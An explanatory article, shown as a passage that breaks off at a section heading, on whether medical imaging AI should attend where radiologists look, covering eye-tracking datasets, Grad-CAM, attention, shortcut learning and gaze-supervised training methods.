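# Whether medical imaging AI should look where clinicians look, and how to check that it does

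## What is compared: expert gaze, saliency maps and model attention

Medical imaging AI is software that takes a scan, such as a chest X-ray, and outputs a finding, a diagnosis or a written report. Most of it consists of neural networks, programs whose millions of internal numbers come from training on past scans. People can't simply read those numbers to find out why a model gave a particular answer. One way to investigate is to compare a gaze map with a saliency map. A gaze map shows where a clinician's eyes rested on the image and for how long. A saliency map, or heatmap, is meant to show which parts of the image influenced the model's output. Some researchers train models to make the two maps match. Others use expert gaze only to check a finished model, and still others would judge a model by its results and let it use any part of the scan.

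Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, published a radiologist's gaze map and a model's saliency map for a patient with pneumonia. The radiologist's eyes settled on the opacity, a hazy white patch in the lung. The saliency map, produced by a common method called Grad-CAM, did not clearly highlight the diseased area. The team also trained a network to predict a gaze map alongside its diagnosis. The predicted map resembled the radiologist's, but the network diagnosed about as well as one without the extra task.

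Even if the Grad-CAM map had also landed on the opacity, that would not be enough to conclude that the model found the pneumonia where the radiologist did. The map might misrepresent the model, or the model might have responded to something else in the same spot. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how each kind of map is made.

### From eye movements to a gaze map

When people look at an image, their eyes rest on one spot, take in detail there, and jump to the next. The rests are called fixations, the jumps are called saccades, and the whole sequence is called a scan path. Dwell time is the total time the eyes spend inside a region. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), for instance, divides chest X-rays into a grid of sixteen squares and finds the longest dwell times in the four central ones, over the lungs and heart. The study of radiologists' gaze is much older than medical imaging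 AI. In *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning*, Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues (2024) trace it to 1978, when Kundel and Nodine tracked the gaze of doctors reading chest X-rays.

A typical eye tracker is a camera near the screen that films the eye under infrared light. Once calibrated, software works out the point of gaze from the positions of the pupil and cornea. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes sessions in which each radiologist looked at 13 targets spread over the screen so that the software could match eye positions to screen positions. The tracker then took 1,000 samples a second, and thresholds on speed (35 degrees a second), distance and acceleration separated saccades from fixations.

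To turn fixations into a map, the researchers draw a soft round blob, a Gaussian, at each one and add the blobs up:

$$G(p)=\sum_i d_i\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p-f_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $G(p)$ is the brightness of the map at point $p$, $f_i$ is the position of fixation $i$, $d_i$ is its duration, and $\sigma$, the spread of the blob, is one degree of visual angle. One degree covers a little over a centimetre of the screen at the distance these radiologists sat. A 600-millisecond fixation produces a blob three times as bright as a 200-millisecond one. The blob fades to about 61% of its peak brightness one degree from the centre and to about 14% at two degrees. The blur represents uncertainty about where the eye pointed. Calibration error in the main phase of REFLACX averaged 0.44 degrees, so a sharper map would look more precise than the device is.

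Adding up the fixation blobs discards their order and any hint of what the reader was looking for at each moment. The recordings contain few such hints to begin with, as *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2025) illustrates. Most readings in its data have between 25 and 75 fixations, and it labels the same recordings in three ways, each a plausible account of how radiologists search: as a checklist worked through one finding at a time, as an opportunistic search for everything at once, and as a broad overview followed by a closer look.

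A gaze map of the whole reading also mixes all the findings together. Radiologists in the REFLACX sessions dictated their reports as they read, and they were most likely to be looking at an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they named it. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* uses that timing to make a separate gaze map for each finding, with only the fixations from a window around its mention.

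### The public recordings

Three public datasets supply much of the gaze data in this field.

| Dataset | Chest X-rays | Radiologists | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeGaze | 1,083 | 1 | Gazepoint GP3, 60 samples a second, March–May 2020 |
| REFLACX | 2,616 (3,032 recordings) | 5 | EyeLink 1000 Plus, 1,000 samples a second, November 2020–June 2021 |
| MIMIC-Eye | 3,689 | the same 6 | none of its own; joins the other two to patient records |

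EyeGaze, the dataset of Karargyris and colleagues, contains equal numbers of images of normal chests, pneumonia and heart failure. The radiologist dictated a report on each image, knowing only that the patient had come through an emergency department, and could not adjust the contrast as radiologists normally do. Eye tracking was less accurate than in REFLACX, with an average vertical error of 54 pixels on a screen 1,080 pixels high.

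The REFLACX radiologists could zoom, pan and change the contrast. After dictating, they drew ellipses around the abnormalities they had found. The dataset therefore holds both gaze and expert marks (boxes or outlines around a finding), so one can compare where a radiologist looked with where the same radiologist says the disease is. All five radiologists read the same 109 images. Only one read each of the other 2,507, so we can't tell whether a colleague would have looked elsewhere on those.

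*MIMIC-Eye* (Hsieh, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two gaze datasets in one structure covering 3,192 patients, without adding new gaze data. It links 1,683 of the images to clinical data such as temperature and heart rate.

All of these X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, the archive of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. So much of what the field knows about expert gaze on chest X-rays comes from six readers and one hospital's patients. Newer work is broadening the evidence. *GazeRIB* (2026) uses eight readers, and *GazeXPErT* (2026) covers PET/CT, a scan that uses a radioactive tracer to find cancer, instead of X-rays.

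### How a model turns an image into an answer

An image classifier receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values, often shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), small filters slide over the grid. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high numbers wherever its pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to those feature maps, combining edges into textures and textures into larger shapes. The last layer combines the resulting features into one score per diagnosis, and a function converts each score into a probability.

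The filters start out random, or carry over from a network trained on ordinary photographs, and training adjusts them in small steps, one batch at a time, so that the scores move towards the correct labels. A label such as "pneumonia" usually applies to the whole image and gives no location. As Karargyris and colleagues point out, the network has to find the relevant part of the image unaided. It can use any feature that predicts the label.

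A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design that many VLMs build on. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and feeds the lists to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, as if they were words in a sentence. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel patches becomes a sequence of 196 lists. The language part of a VLM takes in this kind of sequence along with the user's question and produces the answer one word or word fragment at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece at each step. If the answer contains "pneumonia", the model computed that the word was likely at that point.

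People speak loosely of where a model looks. Every pixel enters the calculation every time, but some parts of the image affect the result more than others. A saliency map is an attempt to estimate how much each part matters.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed, is among the most widely used saliency methods in medical imaging. It works on the feature maps of a CNN's last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex but still have a position in the image. It takes two steps:

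$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\qquad\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

In the left-hand formula, $y^c$ is the model's score for diagnosis $c$, before it becomes a probability, and $A_{ij}^k$ is the number in row $i$, column $j$ of feature map $k$. The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A_{ij}^k$ is how fast the score would rise if that number rose slightly. Averaging the gradient over all $Z$ cells gives the feature map's weight, $\alpha_k^c$. The right-hand formula multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU), leaving only evidence for the diagnosis.

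Suppose a made-up network has two feature maps, whose weights for pneumonia are 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell where their values are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so the cell appears bright. In a cell where their values are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, so the cell appears dark.

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, which software stretches to cover the image. A Grad-CAM map therefore looks smooth and blobby, much like a gaze map. The resemblance is coincidental, because the Grad-CAM blur comes from the size of the grid and the gaze blur from uncertainty about where the eye was looking. Grad-CAM also gives one map per diagnosis, while a gaze map normally covers a search for everything that might be wrong. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability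 methods*, expected the two to differ because a radiologist has to inspect healthy areas to clear them, whereas a saliency map ought to mark only the places where a change would alter the model's output.

Grad-CAM works for any output with a gradient, including a word in a VLM's answer. The occlusion test, a cruder alternative, hides one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. It requires a separate run of the model for each hidden part, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass.

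### Three things called attention

Transformers offer another source of maps. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced them, defines attention as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For each patch or word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The dot product of one patch's query and another patch's key measures how well they match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the numbers in a workable range, and the softmax turns each patch's matches into positive fractions that sum to one. These fractions, called attention weights, set how much each patch draws on the value of every other patch when the network computes its next version of the sequence.

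Researchers can colour the patches of an X-ray by their attention weights and present the result as a saliency map, but they must choose which weights to show or how to average them. For a sequence of 196 patches, a single attention unit has a table of 196 × 196 = 38,416 weights, and a transformer with twelve layers of twelve units has 144 such tables. Past the first layer, each position also carries information drawn from other positions, so a high weight on a patch need not mean that its pixels mattered. The weights also describe an intermediate step in the calculation, with more steps before the answer. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in text classifiers to see how the predictions changed, and found that attention was only a noisy guide to what the model used.

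Using the word "attention" for both clinicians and models causes some confusion. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) defines attention in psychology as the flexible control of limited mental resources, and adds that its relation to the machine-learning tool "is not always clear". A gaze map is indirect evidence of a person's attention. Attention weights are quantities in a formula, and a transformer doesn't have to limit how much of an image it processes. A Grad-CAM map estimates influence after the fact and works even on networks that have no attention weights. Yet *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, describes gaze heatmaps as "human attention labels" and says saliency maps reveal where a model focuses. This vocabulary makes it seem almost obvious that gaze heatmaps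 and saliency maps should match.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The standard example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained CNNs on X-rays from two American hospital systems with very different patients. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured the networks' performance by AUC, the chance that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

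The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places. In external validation, which tests a network on images from a site not used in training, it scored 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave 0.861. The hospital could be identified from the images themselves, since a separate network trained to do this was right on more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals.

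A further experiment by Zech and colleagues comes much closer than this evidence to proving that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue. They rebuilt the training set so that Mount Sinai and the NIH had the same pneumonia rate, 5%, and the network then scored almost the same on images from those two hospitals (0.739) as on images from Indiana (0.732). When they made the hospital a strong predictor of pneumonia, with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 at those two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

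Heatmaps for the network that identified hospitals highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right, a detail that made the study famous. But on average, about 36 of the 49 regions into which the network divided an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The cue was nearly everywhere, very probably including the lungs, where a radiologist would look anyway. Checking heatmaps for bright spots in odd places can therefore miss a shortcut.

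### Three separate claims

So when someone says that a model looks where the radiologist looks, they may be claiming any of three things.

The claim that a model looks where clinicians look may refer to agreement, meaning that the model's saliency map matches a gaze map or an area marked by an expert. Checking this takes two images and a score for their overlap, without running the model again.

They may mean that the map is faithful, in other words that the areas it marks are the ones that change the model's output. Researchers can check this without a radiologist, by altering the image and running the model again. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should play no part in the check, because people can only judge whether an explanation is convincing. They call that quality plausibility, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful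 explanation may be the worst case, since whoever relies on it will believe it. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which suits saliency maps, as no map is a complete account of a network. On brain MRI, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested a training method that shifted saliency towards the tumours, which should make the maps more plausible, but found no consistent gain in faithfulness.

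Or they may mean that the model reasons as the expert does. This is a claim about reliance, meaning what the output depends on regardless of what the map shows, and about the reason for that reliance. For the patient with pneumonia, the saliency map might cover the opacity, and hiding the opacity might make the diagnosis disappear. The map would then agree with the radiologist and be faithful to the model. The radiologist diagnosed pneumonia because of a hazy patch where the lung should have been clear. The network may have done the same, or it may have responded to a faint grain left in that part of the image by the processing at one hospital, where patients happen to be sicker. The saliency map can't show which, because it records positions and both features are in the same place.

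## The case for training models on expert gaze, and how it is done

When two features predict a label equally well, the label alone can't show which one a network should use. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) demonstrated this with two classes of coloured images, each five pixels by five. In one class, the four corners always had the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row always had three different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to sort the images perfectly, but the trained networks used the corner rule every time. When a penalty for depending on the corners was added, the network learned the top-row rule.

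People who train medical models on gaze hope it will teach the models which parts of a scan are signs of disease. If a lung opacity and a hospital's metal marker both predict pneumonia, training on labels alone rewards a network for using either. A radiologist knows that the opacity is the sign of disease and spends time looking at it.

### Why train on gaze

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, argue most directly that gaze can steer models away from shortcuts. They want radiologists' visual attention to "proactively guide the deep model to focus on regions with potential pathology". Their examples are mammograms on which the Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary vision transformer highlight the background instead of the breast. Radiologists have no reason to study the background, so training on their gaze should discourage a model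 from using it. The argument is strongest where data are scarce, because a chance link between background and diagnosis is more likely to hold across a few hundred images than a few hundred thousand. Ma and colleagues add that the regions experts choose should remain useful at new hospitals, since they have already been tested in long clinical practice. But gaze can't help with every shortcut. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, it would rule out the metal token but not the traces of the hospital that ran through most of the image.

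Marks drawn by experts could guide a model in the same way, but they take longer to collect than gaze. In *Follow My Eye*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) timed both methods on knee X-rays, for a network meant to grade osteoarthritis. Recording gaze took 31% to 60% less time than having the same radiologists draw boxes. The saving was largest for the most severe cases, which sometimes needed several boxes. In a clinic, recording gaze could add almost no time, since the radiologist has to read the scan anyway. Saab, Hooper and colleagues hope for this in *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification using Gaze Data*. They describe gaze as "passively and cheaply collected during a clinician's workflow" and expect augmented-reality glasses to make such collection commonplace.

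For now this is mostly a forecast. In both studies the readers went through a calibration, viewed one image at a time in purpose-built software and pressed a key to record each diagnosis. The recordings also needed cleaning. Wang and colleagues filtered out the stretches in which the eyes seemed to be searching. This raised the overlap between gaze and hand-drawn boxes (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) from 32% to only 40%.

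Gaze may also carry knowledge that a label such as "nodule" leaves out, including where to look. Richard White, a consultant radiologist who worked on a gaze project at Cardiff, acknowledges that computers are very good at recognising a lung nodule by its shape and texture. But in Cardiff University's *Knowing where to look* (2025), he says that "knowledge of where to look" is a key part of a radiologist's training, and that some areas need checking on every scan.

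Saab and colleagues tried to measure the extra information. They reduced each recording to a few statistics, such as the total reading time and the number of different patches the reader visited, and found that readers visited fewer patches on abnormal images. Their explanation is a simple model of search in which abnormal regions attract the eye more than normal ones. The chance that a fixation lands on one particular abnormal region is

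$$P=\frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{e^{\Delta}}{s\,e^{\Delta}+(1-s)}$$

where $p$ is the number of regions, $s$ is the fraction of them that are abnormal, and $\Delta$ is how much more rewarding an abnormal region is to look at. Take 100 regions, five of them abnormal, and $\Delta=1$. Each abnormal region then attracts 2.5% of the fixations instead of 1%. The concentration is greatest when the abnormality is small, because a few regions then compete for the extra looks.

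Using only these statistics, Saab and colleagues could distinguish images with disease from images without it, with an AUC of 0.80 for collapsed lungs on X-rays and 0.93 for tumours on brain MRI. So gaze is informative, but some of that information reflects what the reader has already concluded, since someone who has found a tumour stares at it. The MRI readers were the researchers themselves, trained by a radiologist, so the 0.93 isn't evidence about expert gaze.

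Another argument is that training on expert gaze could make a model's work easier for clinicians to check. Many radiologists read a chest X-ray in a fixed order: airways, breathing, circulation, diaphragm, then external and foreign material. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, which introduces a vision-language model called GazeX, argues that a model trained to inspect images as radiologists do can leave a record for them to audit. They could see whether it inspected the bases of the lungs, and which spot it offers as evidence for each finding. When a system reports a collapsed lung with no location, the radiologist has to search the whole image again to confirm it. Awasthi, Le and colleagues, in *Bridging human and machine intelligence*, similarly complain that unexplained false alarms waste radiologists' time, and they want explanations that correspond "to the radiologist's thought process and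 workflow". Whether such a record would reduce missed findings is unknown, and *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* leaves that to future studies with readers.

Jeremy Wolfe, who heads the Visual Attention Lab at Harvard, told Morton in *Can eye gaze data from radiologists make AI more human?* that the point of feeding human data into a model is to make it more human in a sense, and so "a better partner for another human doing the task". Kaveri Thakoor, who built a tool for diagnosing eye disease using ophthalmologists' recorded eye movements, described a similar aim to Columbia University: "a true collaborator, one that learns from the best doctors".

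On Wolfe's view, the model should learn not only which spots on the image are suspicious but also what drives the eye movements, and a gaze map contains little information about the latter. Training methods differ in how much of the gaze recording they use and how closely they make the model follow it.

### Penalising the difference between two maps

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is large when the model's answers are wrong. The most direct way to use gaze is to add a second term that is large when the maps disagree:

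$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,D(S,G)$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss for wrong diagnoses, $S$ is the saliency map, $G$ is the gaze map, and $D$ measures the difference between the two maps. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts relative to the diagnostic loss. An early example, *Improving Sample Complexity with Observational Supervision*, penalised disagreement between the regions a person looked at longest and those that influenced the model most.

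Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the knee X-rays. At each training step their network computes a class activation map, a forerunner of Grad-CAM:

$$S^c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\,f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight the network's last layer gives that feature map when scoring grade $c$. The same feature values and weights produce both the network's map and its score. For images with a gaze recording, training also compares the network's map with the gaze map cell by cell and adjusts the network to reduce the squared differences. For other images, it uses only the label. In the main experiments, only 100 of as many as 1,000 training images had gaze recordings. The trained network needs only the X-ray.

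Radiologists differ in how they search, so Wang and colleagues didn't want to insist on an exact match. They let the training set the strictness itself:

$$L_{\text{gaze}}=\frac{E}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma$$

where $E$ is the average squared difference and $\sigma$ is a number that the training adjusts along with the network. A large $\sigma$ softens the penalty, but the second term charges for it. For a given $E$ the cheapest choice is $\sigma^2=E$, so the effective weight on the mismatch, $1/(2\sigma^2)$, is low while the maps are far apart and rises as they get closer. (The paper has the formula turning into plain squared error at $\sigma=0$, which would mean dividing by zero. Any fixed $\sigma$ above zero does the job.) Since one $\sigma$ serves every image, it can't distinguish a knee on which radiologists would look in different places from one on which they would all look at the same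 spot.

Squared error is only one choice of $D$. Riju, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *Eyes on the Image*, add four together.

| $D$ | Formula | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\sum(S-G)^2$ | Every cell is equally bright in both maps |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | $\sum G\log(G/S)$, with each map scaled to sum to 1 | Every cell has the same share of the total brightness |
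| Correlation loss | $1-\rho(S,G)$, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation | The pattern is the same, at any brightness or contrast |
| Centre-of-mass distance | $\lVert c(S)-c(G)\rVert$, where $c$ is a map's balance point | The balance points coincide, whatever the pattern |

The choice of measure affects which mistakes are penalised most. Suppose a radiologist divides their time equally between two areas of an image, and the saliency map puts 99% of its brightness on one. The squared error is 0.48 and the KL divergence is 1.61. If instead the radiologist spends 99% of the time on one area and the map covers both equally, the squared error is still 0.48, but the KL divergence falls to 0.64. KL therefore penalises a model more for missing areas the expert looked at than for highlighting extra ones. Centre-of-mass distance would be a poor guide on its own, because a single blob over the heart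 can have the same centre of mass as two blobs in the lungs.

Riju and colleagues give more weight to good-quality recordings with many fixations. They set $\lambda$ to 0.3 and take this to mean that gaze supplies 30% of the training signal. The real share could be much larger or smaller, because $\lambda$ only multiplies $D$, whose size depends on the units and on how far apart the maps are. They compare gaze with a map that a small add-on network produces from the model's combined features. A good score therefore shows that those features can predict gaze, but not that the model bases its diagnosis on the same places.

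With a class activation map, the penalty directly constrains only the saliency map. The network can still use any feature inside the area the radiologist looked at, whether that is the narrowing of a joint or the grain of the image. Ross and colleagues state the premise that all such training depends on, which is that if an explanation faithfully describes a model's behaviour, constraining the explanation should change the behaviour too. If the explanation isn't faithful, a network might satisfy the penalty by changing its map and little else.

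### Penalising sensitivity outside a region

Ross and colleagues avoided asking for a particular map. They specified which inputs ought to be irrelevant, and penalised the model for being sensitive to them:

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_n\sum_d\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^{2}}_{\text{right reasons}}+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

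In the first term, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives that class, so the term is large when the correct class gets a low probability. In the second, $x_{nd}$ is the value of pixel $d$ in image $n$, and the derivative, called the input gradient, measures how much the log probabilities change as that pixel changes. $A_{nd}$ is 1 for pixels that should be irrelevant and 0 for the rest, so the penalty applies only to those marked 1. The last term is a routine precaution that keeps the network's parameters, $\theta_i$, small.

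Ross and colleagues decided against the alternative of rewarding large gradients in the right places. They reasoned that a model that is confident about an easy case should have small gradients everywhere, and that nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be in other cases.

They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits, with a small grey square added in one corner as a shortcut. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but 55% in the test, compared with 96% in the test on digits without squares. Applying the penalty to the squares overcame the problem. In the experiment with coloured corners, marking 50 images, 0.2% of the dataset, was enough to switch the network to the other rule, provided every training batch included some of them. This is encouraging for training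 on gaze data, which exist for only a few thousand X-rays.

To use gaze here, one would set $A_{nd}$ to 1 wherever the radiologist never looked. This is riskier than marking a planted square, since an area without fixations can still matter to the diagnosis. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over deleting the marked inputs partly because people's marks may be imprecise.

The penalty discourages the output from responding to slight changes in the unviewed pixels of the marked training images. It doesn't limit which features the network can depend on inside the viewed area. A gradient is also a poor guide to how the output responds to large changes, so a model could ignore a slight darkening of a metal token and still respond when the token disappears.

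### Hiding what nobody looked at

A mask gives a firmer guarantee than a penalty, because a network can't use pixels it never receives. EG-ViT, a model by Ma and colleagues, shrinks the gaze map to the 14 × 14 grid of image patches. One version keeps the 49 patches with the most gaze, wherever they are. Another keeps a 7 × 7 block around the brightest point on the gaze map. The mask sets the remaining patches to zero before the transformer's first layer.

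But EG-ViT then adds all 196 original patches back just before the last layer, because Ma and colleagues worried that a strict mask would discard useful background and the patches' relative positions. The last layer can therefore draw on the whole image, including metal tokens. The earlier layers must build their features from the places the radiologist looked at most, but the model can still use shortcuts from elsewhere in the image through the last layer.

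Dimming is a milder version, in which a patch keeps brightness in proportion to the gaze it received. A model can still use a dimmed patch, especially if later layers amplify it.

Even a strict mask can introduce a shortcut. If readers focus on tumours but look more widely across healthy scans, the shape of the visible area hints at the diagnosis, and a network could learn from that shape instead of the tissue. EG-ViT fixes the number of visible patches, which hides how widely the reader looked but not how the patches are arranged. Masking also requires gaze data for every image, so a hospital that kept using masks after training would need an eye tracker at the reading desk or software to predict where a radiologist would look.

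### Gaze as an input, or as something to predict

Some models take the gaze recording as a second input. In one design by Karargyris and colleagues, a network extracts features from a sequence of gaze heatmaps and combines them with features from the X-ray. This design doesn't constrain which part of the image the model uses. The model can draw on both sources, or it can infer the radiologist's opinion from the gaze and largely ignore the X-ray. Saab and colleagues object on practical grounds that such a model needs a gaze recording for every new patient.

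For some purposes, it is acceptable for a system to need gaze data each time it is used. Awasthi and colleagues' system takes a video of a radiologist's fixations together with the written report, and outputs which finding the radiologist was considering at each moment. It needs a completed reading, so it is better suited to teaching than to a first diagnosis. *GazeRefine* (Benyahia, Tliba and colleagues, 2026) uses live gaze to outline bowel polyps, or the prostate on an MRI scan. The clinician looks at the target, and the software extends the outline to areas with similar features, without having been trained for that task. Where an eye tracker is impractical, a mouse may be enough. RSNA News describes a teaching tool that uses the cursor as a proxy for gaze, developed by a team working on missed findings in chest X-rays.

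The alternative is to make gaze a target, so that the model must predict it from the image and needs no eye tracker afterwards. Saab and colleagues train one network on several tasks at once:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_0\big(A_0f(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\,\ell_j\big(A_jf(x_i),h_{ij}\big)\right]$$

The shared part of the network, $f$, turns image $x_i$ into a list of features. The output layer $A_0$ uses these features to predict the diagnosis $y_i$, and each further layer $A_j$ uses them to predict one gaze statistic $h_{ij}$, such as the number of patches visited. The losses $\ell_0$ and $\ell_j$ measure the prediction errors, and $\alpha_j$ weights each gaze task. After training, the model uses only $f$ and $A_0$.

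This forces the shared features to contain enough information to predict how a radiologist would read the image, but the diagnosis layer does not have to use that information. That may be why learning to predict gaze maps did little to improve the diagnoses of the network Karargyris and colleagues trained.

Saab and colleagues use the gaze statistics to guess labels for archives that have gaze data but no labels. On a small labelled set, they fit two bell curves to each statistic, one for normal images and one for abnormal. They then use Bayes' theorem to convert the statistics for a new reading into a probability of disease, and apply a cut-off to get a label for training an ordinary CNN. Gaze here replaces the radiologist's verdict and gives the network no information about where the disease is.

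A model can also be trained only to predict gaze, and its predictions passed to another system. The Cardiff team trained one on more than 100,000 eye movements by 13 radiologists reading fewer than 200 chest X-rays. MedGaze, a similar tool from the University of Houston, predicts where a radiologist will look next. Its developer, Hien Van Nguyen, says in Applied Radiology's *AI System Predicts Radiologists’ Eye Movements to Enhance Diagnostic Accuracy and Training* (2025) that the aim is to help machines and trainees think more like experts.

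*XGLASS* (2026) extends the idea to CT scans, which consist of many slices. One CT dataset has only 57 distinct pairings of a gaze path with a report, too few to show reliably where readers look for each disease. *XGLASS* therefore uses gaze data from chest X-rays, ordering the CT slices for a given disease according to how radiologists' gaze is distributed from the top of the chest to the bottom. The X-ray and CT gaze profiles are similar, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.96. Gaze guides the choice of slices but does not constrain what the model uses within a slice.

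### Linking words to places

Many recent models learn from pairs of images and reports before they learn any particular task, a stage called pretraining. In the common contrastive form, one network turns the X-ray into a list of numbers and another does the same for the text. Training makes the lists similar if the X-ray and the report belong together, and dissimilar if they don't:

$$L_k=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{kk}/\tau)}{\sum_l\exp(s_{kl}/\tau)}$$

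where $s_{kl}$ is the similarity between X-ray $k$ and report $l$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates close matches from near misses. *Mining Gaze for Contrastive Learning toward Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2023) applies this to images alone and counts two scans as a pair if a radiologist's gaze followed similar patterns on both.

Pairing a whole report with a whole image doesn't show which sentence refers to which part of the lung. Gaze can help, because in the public datasets radiologists spoke while they looked. Ma, Jiang and colleagues use this in EGMA, a system described in *Eye-gaze Guided Multi-modal Alignment for Medical Representation Learning*. They cut the dictation into sentences and make a gaze map for each. The model computes how similar each sentence is to each patch of the X-ray, which gives a table with a row per sentence and a column per patch. The gaze maps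 give a second table of the same size, with a 1 where the radiologist looked at the patch while speaking the sentence and a 0 elsewhere. Training pushes the first table towards the second. A further step uses the gaze to build a stand-in for each patch from the matching sentences, and for each sentence from the matching patches, then trains the stand-ins to resemble the originals. Training omits the gaze terms for images without gaze recordings, so the X-rays in MIMIC-Eye can be mixed with others that have none.

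A table of ones and zeros treats a patch that the radiologist glanced at like one that held the eye for seconds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like Radiologists*, object to this and keep the proportions. Their model, CoGaze, compares each sentence's distribution of gaze with the model's distribution of similarity, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(G,S)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(G\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(S\,\Vert\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(G+S)$$

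This measure is symmetric in $G$ and $S$, so it penalizes missing an area the radiologist looked at as much as adding one the radiologist skipped. Liu and colleagues also reject the older method of overlaying the heatmap on the X-ray, because a model may mistake the overlay for part of the patient's anatomy.

Both systems train the features of an image patch to match the words radiologists used while looking at it. They use gaze only in pretraining, so building a classifier on those features later doesn't require an eye tracker. However, that classifier can still base its answer on patches that don't match the words.

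### Teaching the order of inspection

GazeX, the vision-language model in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, keeps some of the viewing order that gaze maps lose. For each finding, the developers take the fixations from the 2.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned it, and software groups them into clusters, each with a centre and a box. Each cluster becomes one frame in a short "attention video" laid over the X-ray. The frames follow the order in which the radiologist visited the clusters, and a last frame shows them all. The videos for all the findings are then joined into one for the whole report.

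The model then trains on three tasks. Given a finding, it outputs the clusters with their centres and boxes. It learns to connect the videos with the findings and with the complete report. It also restores shuffled frames to their original order. For a finding at the base of the left lung, for instance, a radiologist may look there first and then at the right side for comparison, and the model must reproduce both the places and their order.

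Once trained, GazeX needs only the X-ray, and can output findings along with the places it associates with them. This comes closest to the auditable trail its developers want, and to Wolfe's hope of learning what lies behind the eye movements. But training scores the steps as outputs, just as it scores the words of the report. A human reader looks at one place before deciding where to look next, whereas GazeX can process every patch of the X-ray before it produces its first step. It could therefore list the places a radiologist would visit even if it reached the diagnosis another way.

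## The case for using gaze only as a check, and the case for judging models by results alone

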